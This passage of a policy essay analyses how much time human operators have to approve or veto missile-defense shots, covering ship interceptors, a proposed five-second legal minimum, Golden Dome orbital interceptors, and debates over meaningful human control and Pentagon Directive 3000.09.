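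A ship could instead launch two interceptors at once. If each has an 80 percent chance of hitting and they fail independently, the pair has the same 96 percent chance as shoot-look-shoot, and the operator keeps the 11 seconds. But the ship then uses two interceptors on every missile instead of 1.2 on average, so a magazine of 60 would be enough for 30 missiles instead of about 50.

A smaller keep-out range gives the operator 7 more seconds but makes the ship less safe. If we ignore air resistance, a fragment from an intercept 5 km away needs an upward speed of about 28 m/s from the explosion to reach the ship, compared with 9 m/s from 2 km away. An intercept at 2 km would also happen within range of the Phalanx gun, which opens fire at about 3.2 km, so the ship would lose the gun as a separate last layer of defense.

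Against a ballistic missile, a ship gains more time from distance than from a taller mast. By the earlier formula, moving the ship from 100 km to 300 km from the launcher lengthens the missile's flight by about 100 seconds. But the ship may be there to protect merchant vessels that can't move away with it, and an air base can't move at all. Extra ships are expensive, partly because a navy usually needs three to five to keep one in a given place, according to Druggan. The others are in maintenance, in training or on their way.

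### What an elevated radar buys

A radar about 490 m above the water could detect the missile at 100 km, so almost any aircraft flies high enough to carry one. The gain from 11 to 96 seconds assumes that the radar's data reach the ship without further delay.

The crew can use the extra time to deliberate or to take more shots. If the ship fires only once, as late as possible, the operator has 96 seconds to decide. Two attempts with a 5-second check between them leave 76 seconds, and three attempts leave 36. Three attempts raise the chance of a hit to about 99 percent, but the first intercept has to happen 31 km out, beyond the ship's horizon. That requires an interceptor that doesn't depend on the ship's radar near the target.

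The U.S. Navy has a system for hitting targets that its ships can't detect. CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)* explains that this interceptor carries its own radar seeker and can hit such targets using data from other sensors. *US Navy 'Desert Ship' Strikes Dummy Aircraft with New Missile System* (2015) describes a test in New Mexico against a supersonic target over the horizon, part of a program that uses an airborne sensor to relay data. NAVSEA later counted ten consecutive successful live-fire tests of this kind. In another test, according to CSIS, an F-35 fighter found a cruise missile target and sent the data to an Aegis system, which then launched an SM-6.

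These tests show that over-the-horizon shots are possible, but not that a ship can count on the extra time. Druggan points out that data from remote sensors add delay and navigation error. He also says remote data have quadrupled the area he can defend with one type of ballistic missile interceptor. If that area is roughly circular, its radius has only about doubled, and we can infer little from the increase about how long a person has to decide.

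The aircraft are expensive and vulnerable. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), which campaigns for more missile defense, reports that Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3G radar plane on an unprotected taxiway in Saudi Arabia. The fleet had already shrunk to 16. The group cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than $700 million for a replacement. If the plane is on the ground or the data link fails, as the one on USS Gettysburg did for about three hours before the shootdown, the crew again has only 11 seconds, and it may be less prepared for that than a crew that never had more time.

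A longer reach also makes it harder to know what the target is. A 2012 U.S. Navy briefing lists manned aircraft among the targets for over-the-horizon shots. A crew that fires at an aircraft its own radar has not detected depends on the network for the aircraft's identity as well as its position.

### Deciding before the alarm

Crews can also gain time by doing some of the work before an attack. At 15 seconds per aircraft, a ship's crew takes ten minutes to check 40 aircraft. If an alarm leaves them only one minute, they can check four. But if they have already identified all 40 and two new tracks appear, they can check both with 30 seconds left.

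Agreed routes make these checks faster. If returning jets fly down a known corridor at a known time, the crew can see at a glance that a track fits. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its air defense forces to take account of the host country's airspace requirements so that they do not threaten civilian and neutral traffic. A government can go further and close its airspace. If Iran had done so on the morning of Flight 752, the airliner would not have been in the air for the operator to identify.

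Each of these measures has drawbacks. Closing airspace strands passengers. An enemy who learns where a corridor runs can fly down it, and a damaged jet may be unable to stay in it. An identification also lasts only as long as the radar holds the track. If the track breaks and a new one appears nearby, the crew has to work out whether it is the same aircraft, possibly during a raid.

Flight data help if everyone has them. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance blames the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait on a "disconnected national air picture" and says CENTCOM confirmed the failure. A connected picture would presumably have shown the Kuwaiti side where the American jets were, but the group doesn't describe what the people who fired could see.

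Software can do some of the sorting. Druggan's example is two aircraft in close formation far from any airport, which are probably military and deserve a closer look. An aircraft that turns hard is probably not an airliner. He thinks better displays could considerably improve crews' performance, and that the Navy's displays still need a lot of improvement.

Filipoff argues that crews should write the rules for automatic engagement well before a fight, tailor them to different situations, and choose among them under fire instead of rewriting them. Because the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the authority to identify, commit and engage separately, a headquarters can also delegate the first two in advance and keep only the last. That would shorten the exchange of messages, though even one 20-second message is too long in the 11-second example.

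### Calling back an interceptor

If the operator can destroy an interceptor in flight, the launch is not the last moment to stop a mistake. The gain is

extra time = interceptor's flight time − time for the abort to take effect

In the 11-second example, the interceptor flies for 5.6 seconds. If the operator takes one second to reach the control and the command takes another to reach the interceptor, the operator gains less than 4 seconds. The option to abort helps more against the low-flying aircraft in the earlier table. The interceptor flies for 33 seconds to meet the aircraft at 30 km, so the operator gains about 31 seconds on top of the original 27.

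A crew could therefore launch at a doubtful aircraft and continue checking. But even in a system that needs consent to fire, the operator has only a veto after launch, because the interceptor will hit the aircraft unless somebody acts. Some missiles receive no commands after launch, so the operator can't call them off. Every unnecessary launch also uses up an interceptor.

The operator also has to keep watching a track that seems settled while others are waiting, which is hard in a raid. If someone else doubts the target, the abort order has to reach the right console in time. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Marine Corps Times reports that by the time commanders saw what was happening near the USS Gettysburg, it was too late to use the word. Once the crew of the first jet had ejected, a successful abort could not have saved the plane.

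An abort can also stop a correct shot. In June 2017, a sailor wrongly marked the target in a missile defense test as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself, according to CSIS. When the Missile Defense Agency blamed the sailor, it had ruled out the interceptor and Aegis as the root cause but was still reviewing the failure. In a real attack, the same mistake would have let a ballistic missile through.

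### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the lethal engagement that follows. ARI based the number mainly on the driver studies discussed earlier. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress, as the government already does for covert action and some cyber operations. ARI wants the burden of justification to fall on those who would remove the person from the decision.

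ARI presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders can extend, for example where many civilians live nearby. It accepts that operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question recommendations, but it argues that none of these can help an operator who has no time to use them. This seems right, and it is the best reason to have some minimum.

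A military objection is that an enemy without such a rule could fire first. ARI concedes this but replies that American forces already operate with delays, such as when data arrive late. This only partly answers the objection, because the five seconds would often add to those delays.

By default, the rule would cover lethal decisions about "people or platforms", such as aircraft, ships and vehicles. ARI excludes systems that stop rockets, mortar bombs and anti-tank grenades, along with "other inbound intercepts", because their engagement window is "a function of physics".

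### Does the exemption hold?

Physics clearly fixes the timeline for anti-tank grenades. A grenade fired from 100 m away at 250 m/s arrives in 0.4 seconds, which is less time than the average driver in the earlier studies needed just to look up. Better radar or earlier warning could not give a human time to decide about that particular grenade. Much the same is true of the mortar bomb fired from 2 km away, which left 3 seconds.

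For other inbound weapons, the reason ARI gives is wrong, or at least incomplete. The same 850 m/s missile leaves an operator between zero and 96 seconds, depending on the defender's choices. Even the unimproved ship has 11 seconds, enough for a five-second wait. Against the slower sea-skimming missile, the operator would still have about 46 seconds with shoot-look-shoot. A small attack drone leaves about two and a half minutes. Drones are also hard to classify under such a rule, because a drone that explodes on its target is both a platform and a munition.

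ARI could defend the exemption without relying on physics. The crew can't change the antenna or summon a radar plane once the missile is in sight, and a law that made them wait would punish them for other people's choices. Waiting also reduces the number of interceptors a ship can launch during a raid. If the ship in the example can launch one interceptor a second, it can launch about eleven in 11 seconds, but only six if it has to wait five seconds first.

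This is a good argument for an exemption in a large raid or at very short range, but not for every incoming missile. Congress could base the exemption on time instead of the type of target. Patriot's software already calculated the time to last launch in 1987, so a system could wait five seconds whenever that much time remained and otherwise follow its pre-set default. Commanders would need a separate exception for raids. Such a rule would stop a slow drone from getting the same exemption as a grenade, although it is harder to write than ARI's and relies on the software's estimate of the time.

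The bigger problem with exempting inbound weapons is that the software or the crew decides what counts as one. In the Tornado, Karbala, Flight 752 and Gettysburg shootdowns, one or the other reportedly mistook an aircraft for a missile. The exemption would have covered all four shots, at least as the crews understood them. That includes the Tornado shootdown, ARI's main example of why the rule is necessary.

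The Vincennes is the exception because its crew believed the airliner was a fighter. The captain had 220 seconds, and ARI's proposal would have required him to wait at least five of them.

Congress could make the exemption stricter by requiring that an object's measured speed and height fit its label. This should catch most aircraft mislabeled as ballistic missiles, but it would not reliably separate cruise missiles from jets, because some of them fly at similar speeds.

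### What the rule would do for aircraft

When the software correctly recognizes an aircraft, five seconds make little difference to the defense. At 250 m/s, the aircraft flies 1.25 km in that time. The operator had 27 seconds even against the low-flying aircraft in the earlier table.

For the same reason, the rule would rarely give a crew time it did not already have. It would mainly forbid systems that fire at an aircraft immediately. In Patriot's automatic mode, for example, it would in effect exclude the shortest review periods, which is useful protection against a careless setting. The rule may be more useful for newer systems that recommend targets on the ground, which are ARI's main concern.

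It is also unclear what happens after the five seconds. ARI says it wants the default to be semi-autonomous operation, in which the machine waits for a person's approval. But a rule that only requires a five-second delay would also permit a system that fires after the delay unless somebody objects. Congress would have to specify which it means. For a track that might be an airliner, requiring approval is safer, by the same comparison of losses as before.

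The five-second count should also start when the system is able to fire. Near Karbala, the system had presumably recommended an engagement while the launchers were still on standby. If the count had started at the recommendation, it could have run out before anyone ordered the launchers to ready, and the rule would not have delayed the shot.

The rule also doesn't account for how an operator's attention is divided. If six aircraft appear together, the system can hold all six engagements for the same five seconds and still comply with the law, leaving a single operator less than a second for each.

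ARI's second proposal could do more about the choices that shorten the window. It would require AI systems to pass a certification before the military buys them, with a document that lists their known failures and the conditions in which they become unreliable. Congress could add decision windows, which are not on ARI's list. The manufacturer would then have to state how many seconds each type of threat leaves a person to decide, and how that number changes with the firing rule, the keep-out range and the loss of outside radar data. Buyers could compare the cost of more decision time with the cost of a better interceptor before choosing between them.

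## What could a person veto in a shield with interceptors in orbit?

Physicists have estimated what extra decision time would require in Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) quotes his order, which calls for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". These would circle the Earth in large numbers and hit a missile while its motor is still burning.

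### Three to five minutes

A missile in its boost phase has a bright exhaust plume and has usually not yet released its warheads or decoys. After it releases them, a defense such as Ground-based Midcourse Defense has to pick out the warhead from everything around it. Intercepting the missile during boost avoids this problem, but the motors of today's intercontinental missiles burn for only three to five minutes. The CSIS study *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Williams 2022, not the admiral quoted earlier) notes that no American boost-phase system has got past development.

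Interceptors on land or ships often can't get close enough to the missile's path in time. Interceptors in orbit can, but each one passes over a launch site quickly, so the defender needs many of them to ensure that one is always within reach.

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, calculates the time budget for two North Korean missiles. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns out sooner than the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15.

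| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid) | Hwasong-18 (solid) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| Computers have a firing solution | 65 | 45 |
| Latest useful intercept from orbit | 285 | 165 |
| Motor burns out | 289 | 170 |

A firing solution is an estimate of the missile's path that is good enough to launch an interceptor. Subtracting the second row from the third leaves a total of 220 seconds for the decision and the interceptor's flight if the missile is liquid-fuel, and 120 seconds if it is solid-fuel. To protect Alaska as well, the interceptor has to arrive 25 seconds earlier in the first case and 20 in the second.

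### The price of 30 seconds

In the earlier examples, the interceptor's flight time followed from its speed and the defender's position. In orbit, it also depends on how many interceptors the defender has bought:

decision time = latest intercept − time of firing solution − interceptor's flight time

In the smallest constellation that always has an interceptor within reach, the nearest one may need the full 220 or 120 seconds. That leaves no time for a decision, so the system has to fire almost automatically. With more interceptors, the nearest one is closer and can wait. Lamb and colleagues estimate how many interceptors a defender would need:

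| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Four liquid-fuel missiles | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed rises steeply with decision time because the area an interceptor can cover depends on the square of its reach. These interceptors take about 40 seconds to accelerate to 4 km/s, and in that time they travel only as far as they would in 20 seconds at full speed. In the 120 seconds available against the solid-fuel missile, they therefore cover the distance of about 100 seconds at full speed, and a 30-second wait reduces that to 70. The constellation has to grow by a factor of (100/70)², or about 2, which is close to the study's 2.25. By the same rough method, allowing a full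 minute to decide would require about 10,000 interceptors for a single solid-fuel missile.

The study's figures imply a cost of roughly $19 million to $32 million per interceptor in orbit. Giving a person thirty seconds to decide whether to engage one solid-fuel missile takes 2,000 extra interceptors, which would cost about $38 billion to $65 billion. Commercial launches have become much cheaper than the study assumes, but the extra hardware would cost $23 billion to $38 billion even if launches were free.

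An operator would not get all 30 seconds. The earlier *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004) counts every delay after the earliest possible interceptor launch as "decision time", including communication and further work on the missile's path. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) describes the 30 seconds as a chance to gather more information about the missile, so a fully automatic system might also wait.

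Some physicists thought the 2004 estimates were too pessimistic. According to Physics Today's *Boost-phase missile defense debate continues*, Garwin argued that a radar 400 km from the launch site could add tens of seconds. The study group replied that a radar would help only if it were within 300 km of every possible launch site. Lamb and colleagues accept that better sensors and machine learning might save some time, but say nobody has yet worked out how much.

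### What a mistaken shot could hit

A satellite launcher can look much like an intercontinental missile early in its flight. Barton and colleagues conclude that in many cases the defense would have to shoot at every rocket that nobody had cleared before launch. If the sensors can't tell the two apart, separate information such as a launch notice would help an operator more than another 30 seconds to decide.

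Missile tests pose a similar problem. In its 2017 test, the Hwasong-15 climbed to about 4,500 km and came down only 950 km from its launch site. A shield that fired after 65 seconds would have had to detect this unusually steep climb by then, or it could have shot down a test that threatened nobody in the United States.

Whether to fire at a doubtful rocket depends heavily on how its owner would react. Suppose a launch on a quiet day has a one in 20,000 chance of being an attack. Lamb and colleagues estimate that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. If a rocket that isn't attacking would be carrying three astronauts, the earlier formula gives a threshold for firing of about three in a million, so the system should shoot. But if shooting down that rocket also had a 1 percent chance of starting a war that killed ten million people, the expected loss from a mistake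 would be about 100,000 lives. The threshold would rise to about 9 percent, and the system should hold fire. An operator can't work out the risk of war in 30 seconds, so somebody has to consider it beforehand.

Even a correct shot can do harm, because it may stop the motor without destroying the warhead, which then falls short of its target. Lamb and colleagues say a warhead from a North Korean missile could explode in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. They add that this would happen during a nuclear war and probably over a thinly populated area. Barton and colleagues found that protecting friendly countries would sometimes require the interceptor to hit within a window of 5 to 10 seconds, and an operator cannot time a hit that precisely by approving or vetoing the shot.

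Other countries might also misread the interceptor itself. Barton and colleagues warned that large interceptors flying from the Sea of Japan toward China could look like an attack on China or Russia. An interceptor fired from orbit would follow a different path, but a government that saw it accelerate overhead would still have to guess its purpose. Firing an interceptor also leaves a gap in coverage, which other satellites in the smallest constellations would take about 200 seconds to fill.

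### Stopping the shot after launch

An operator might gain time by aborting the shot in flight, as with the interceptors discussed earlier. According to Barton and colleagues, the interceptor needs updated tracking information throughout its flight, and the link that carries this information could in principle also carry an order to abort. If the interceptor launches at once and the order must arrive 10 seconds before impact, the operator has up to 210 seconds with the liquid-fuel missile and 110 with the solid-fuel one.

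That is enough time to call someone who knows about planned satellite launches. The operator could therefore have a usable veto even if the constellation allows no time for consent. But an enemy might try to jam or imitate the veto order, and the launch might already have alarmed another government.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States does not yet have a working shield with interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, the director of the Golden Dome program, said on 17 September 2026 that the shield would come in two stages, according to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would mainly connect existing defenses to protect against small hostile states and surprise attacks on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, would use newer technology. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive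 Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could amount to Ground-based Midcourse Defense with additions such as Patriot batteries.

The orbital interceptors are still prototypes. Arms Control Today reports that 12 contractors have passed a first round of ground tests and that flight tests will begin in 2027. In March, Guetlein estimated that the whole program would cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the full executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but Guetlein says he is building a different system.

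At a conference on 14 September, he said that control of it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that, as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Peacetime control therefore requires a person's consent, but "more automation" could leave the operator with a veto or with no role at all.

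The Pentagon is also asking for software that allows different levels of human control. Military Times describes a September solicitation for a tool that would send alerts with confidence scores. An analyst could act on the alerts, a person could supervise the response, or another machine could respond automatically. The software must display a result within five seconds, and preferably within two. Five seconds would take up a sixth of a 30-second decision time.

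### The case for full automation

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wants to go further than Guetlein. She argues that, because of the timelines, defense against massed missiles and hypersonic salvos requires command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

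In a large attack, a person would probably not have time to decide on each shot. If 100 missiles rose at once and five interceptors could reach each of them, a person who spent one second on each of the 500 possible pairings would need more than eight minutes. Even the slower missile's motor burns for less than five. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who strongly support Golden Dome, also see no time for a human decision on each shot. The defense could fire only one salvo at each missile, so a delay would not leave time for a second attempt.

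Full automation is harder to justify where people have more time. Against a single missile from a small state, the midcourse defense leaves people roughly the 11 minutes estimated earlier, so Porter's argument does not require the 2028 stage to work without them. The boost-phase layer leaves too little time even for one missile, but if it held fire, the midcourse layer could still stop the warhead. If the midcourse layer had an even chance of doing so, holding fire in the boost phase would lead to half as many deaths on average as it would with no midcourse layer. The reduction would be smaller if Lamb and colleagues are right that current American defenses have a low capability against such missiles.

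### Who sets the level of automation?

Guetlein's sliding scale fits the earlier calculation that automatic fire is easier to justify during a raid than on a quiet day. But Gopalaswamy and Dant object that he describes "a slider without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take without human approval, and what happens if an enemy learns what moves the slider.

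The evidence required to switch the shield to automatic matters as much as who switches it. Suppose a rule does so when the shield's satellites report three launches at once. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five, and Petrov recognized the alarm as false. Under such a rule, the decision would no longer have been his. Intelligence about preparations for an attack would be better evidence, since a sensor fault can't produce it.

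An enemy could also exploit the rule for switching the shield to automatic. Barton and colleagues point out that an attacker might fire smaller missiles first to exhaust the interceptors. If those missiles also triggered the switch, the shield would use up its interceptors faster. An enemy who wanted the shield to stay in its peacetime setting would avoid visible preparation.

This is a problem for a program that gives priority to stopping surprise attacks on national leaders. Such an attack would probably arrive while the system still required human consent, and it might kill the people with the authority to switch the system to automatic. The existing defenses planned for 2028 may leave enough time for consent. Once the boost-phase layer is in orbit, the United States would have to buy enough interceptors to allow time for consent, leave that layer on automatic even in peacetime, or accept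 that the layer may not stop a surprise attack.

People also disagree about how senior the person in charge should be. In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), the retired Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler argues for pushing authority down to "the lowest level possible", because some threats appear without warning. He cites an incident over El Paso, Texas, in which somebody engaged a drone or balloon and the aviation authorities closed the airspace, though he said he did not know the details. Gopalaswamy and Dant give a stronger example, in which drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023 and nobody there had the authority to act.

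A junior officer can be given authority to turn on automatic fire against drones over a base, where a wrong shot usually has local consequences. An interceptor fired over China could start an international crisis, so that decision should be made at a higher level. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes a named authority who can order and override the machine's allocation decisions in a declared emergency and is accountable for them. This would settle who decides when to turn on automatic fire, provided that a deputy can take over if that person is dead or out of reach.

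### Decisions before launch

People can make most of the remaining decisions before any rocket leaves the ground. The most useful decision may be to clear satellite launches in advance. A government could announce the time, place and direction of a launch, and an officer could check the notice and tell the system not to fire. An attacker could announce a false satellite launch as cover, so the officer might also put the midcourse defense on alert.

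The firing rules could limit automatic fire to certain launch areas or a certain number of interceptors. They could also require human consent again after an hour unless someone renewed the automatic setting. An expiry time would help prevent a crew from leaving automatic fire on after a raid, but it could end the protection during a long attack.

Crews and commanders would have to rehearse such rules. Gopalaswamy and Dant take as their model Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection without asking anyone. Its staff wrote the rules beforehand and practiced them against thousands of real launches. But a rule good enough for sirens may not be good enough for interceptors, because a false warning sends people to shelters for no reason, while a false intercept could destroy another country's rocket.

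Other governments can't easily check a software rule, so a physical limit may reassure them more. Lamb and colleagues describe proposals to put interceptors on drones near North Korea that could not threaten current Russian or Chinese intercontinental missiles. But they estimate that these drones could not reliably stop North Korea's solid-fuel missile. Interceptors in orbit pass over many countries, so Russia and China would have to trust software rules to keep them from firing at Russian and Chinese rockets.

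The people who buy the constellation also decide, perhaps ten years in advance, how much time a future operator will have. With 500 interceptors, the operator would have 30 seconds to decide about a single liquid-fuel missile. But the shield would often have no interceptor within reach of a solid-fuel missile, a type North Korea already has.

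## Does a veto of a few seconds count as human control?

Whoever decides how many orbital interceptors to buy also decides whether a future operator has 30 seconds to veto a shot or no time at all. It is debatable whether that person or the operator controls the shot, and the same question arises with any system that fires unless a person stops it. Some researchers think human control requires a person who can judge each shot. Others think commanders exercise control earlier, when they switch a system on and set its limits. Some people also doubt that human control is the right standard, because a person's check can make a defense worse.

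The usual term in this debate is meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much human judgment the use of force requires. According to Bode and Watts, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it has since become a focus of UN talks on autonomous weapons.

### A person who can judge each shot

Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "effectively meaningless" in some situations. They rely on their catalogue of 28 systems and on four cases: Iran Air 655, Flight 752, the Patriot shootdowns, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014. They mean partly that operators can't deliberate, because the systems are too fast, the tasks too complex and the demands on the operator too great. They also mean that control has come to mean less over time, as militaries handed one task after another to machines and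 left operators with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex".

Bode and Watts argue that this gradual change matters beyond missile defense. At least 89 militaries use air defense systems, and the debate on autonomous weapons mostly treats these systems as unproblematic because they operate within strict limits. Bode and Watts argue that decades of using them have created an unspoken norm that passive supervision is an acceptable role for a person. A treaty requiring meaningful human control might then change little, since a government could claim that someone watching a countdown already provides it.

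Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the machine's decision instead of trusting it too much. Bode and Watts add that operators should "of course" be able to abort an attack, which is all that a veto alone allows. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but because of its training and its poor picture of the airspace, it did not fully meet any of the three conditions.

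None of the three conditions specifies a number of seconds. A crew can learn the system's weaknesses months in advance and build a picture of the airspace before an attack, so only the scrutiny has to fit in the decision window. A captain in the Red Sea who knew his equipment and was expecting a missile could perhaps meet all three conditions in 15 seconds, while the captain of the Vincennes did not meet all three in 220. A short veto can therefore count as meaningful control by these conditions, but only if the crew has done most of the preparation before the alarm.

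The four cases are all failures, so they can support the claim that human control is sometimes empty, but they can't show how often. The lack of successful cases is a bigger problem for the claim about a norm, which is hard to test because Bode and Watts describe the norm as implicit. In two of the cases, Iran Air 655 and Flight 752, a person ordered the shots. Those cases support the view that approval can be as empty as a veto, but they are weaker evidence about systems that fire by themselves.

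### Commanders who set the rules

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, thinks people can exercise judgment before an engagement and do not need to press a button at the end. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) describes how the commander of an Aegis ship chooses different levels of autonomy for different expected threats, depending on where the ship is. The ship's automatic responses then carry out the commander's intent, although the commander does not make every decision.

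Limits set in advance can also prevent more wrong shots than a veto does. Suppose a friendly aircraft meets a ship's conditions for automatic fire once in every 1,000 hours. If the crew leaves the automatic mode on for six months, or 4,380 hours, the ship would fire an average of about 4.4 wrong shots without a veto, or 0.44 if operators veto 90 percent of them. If the crew turns the mode on only during raids, for 20 hours in total, the average is 0.02 even if nobody uses the veto. The veto alone therefore leaves about 22 times as many wrong shots as the limit alone.

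However, the gun is not ready if an attack comes outside those 20 hours, as happened on USS Stark. Friendly aircraft may also be more likely to meet the conditions during a raid, when jets return low, fast and sometimes damaged.

Bode and Watts accept that air defense systems operate with controlled settings and in controlled environments. They count these limits as one component of meaningful control, alongside the technology and the interaction between operator and machine. But they call the interaction decisive because it is the only component that applies to the specific use of the weapon.

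Davidovic rejects that priority. She sees no significant moral difference between an operator who picks one target from some data and an operator who draws a box on a map and defines the targets inside it from equally good data. The comparison depends heavily on whether the data are equally good. An officer who writes a rule at noon can describe what an attacking missile looks like, but can't know that a particular jet will return at eleven at night with no working IFF reply. The operator at the console has an advantage over that officer only if the console shows information the rule does not already use.

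### A check that makes the defense worse

Davidovic also argues that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts people from better safeguards. She thinks it is a factual question whether a system works better with a person in the loop, and that some systems work worse with one. Her examples include ships' self-defense systems in autonomous mode, which have to react faster than people can. If a person's check makes such a system less safe, she says, the check will be very hard to justify as a safety measure.

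Davidovic also points out that militaries test a weapon together with trained operators, and that developers often change the display when the combination performs badly. She imagines an accurate targeting aid that testers distrust whenever an object resembling a school bus stands near the target. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then accept the aid's recommendations more often, and correctly. The whole system has improved because the operator is more likely to agree with the machine, but Davidovic doubts that such agreement is meaningful control.

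Operators can end up deferring to a machine even when they have several chances to intervene. In CODE, an American program for cooperating drones, a person draws the search area, confirms the targets and approves the attack. Davidovic thinks developers could tune the displays for all three steps until operators routinely accept what the machine proposes.

She does not argue for automation in every case. She says militaries should perhaps not use AI at all for some purposes, such as robots that hunt people by facial recognition. She also gives no measurements for missile defense, and claims only that the human check should be removed if it makes the defense worse. Applying her claim to a particular system requires evidence of the check's effect on that system.

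### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than meaningful human control, and they allow commanders as well as operators to exercise that judgment. Senior officials reviewing a new design must check that it allows such judgment in the planning and use of the weapon. The directive can therefore be read to mean that an officer who sets the rules beforehand is exercising the required judgment.

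The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. If its design lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", it belongs to a subgroup called operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Patriot's automatic mode nominally fits this description, but the definition sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene. On a strict reading, a system that always fires before its operator can react would not belong to the subgroup.

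Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised systems can skip this review if they engage "materiel targets" in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers the defense of staffed bases, crewed ships and vehicles, and some uncrewed ones. A shortage of time therefore helps a system qualify for a lighter review, although Bode and Watts see it as a reason to doubt that anyone is in control.

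The exemption applies only to the senior review. Developers still have to test the weapon realistically, give operators a display they can understand, and obtain a legal review, and the services have to certify that operators are trained. The directive also calls for low risks of failure. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, which does not require avoiding all risk by never firing. It does not specify an acceptable level.

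Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon helps answer whether an operator facing a large raid can approve many shots at once. The operator has to select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class of targets. The system would therefore seem to remain semi-autonomous if the operator approves fire at one salvo on the screen, but not if the operator approves fire at every ballistic missile in the next hour.

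As Horowitz pointed out, none of this requires a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to ethical, legal and security concerns and finds that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have become public. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have meanwhile been working on their own rules.

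NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In missile defense terms, that is a move from consent to a veto. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is hard to reconcile with Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode, unless the official was excluding older automation or did not regard those shots as critical decisions. According to Just Security, people routinely confuse the categories of autonomous weapons, and the official's statement seems to be an example.

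### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, how long they operate, the area they cover, and their use near civilians. It also called for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

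A ship's gun that shoots only at missiles would normally fall under these limits rather than either ban. Over open sea, with no airliners nearby, it could meet most of them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode beside a civil air route would have more trouble meeting them, because civilians are present. Both could have trouble with the requirement to intervene in time, which the Red Cross does not specify in seconds.

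The UN talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross urged governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group's current mandate leads up to a review conference in November 2026. Its draft text from May 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks.

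An operator who watches a launch and does nothing has arguably not intervened, so this wording could cover a supervised defensive gun. But governments have not adopted it, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. It is therefore unclear whether a future treaty would cover existing missile defenses, or what it would require of their operators. Bode and Watts want governments to disclose how they operate these systems now, so that current practice does not become the standard by default.

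### When is a veto worth having?

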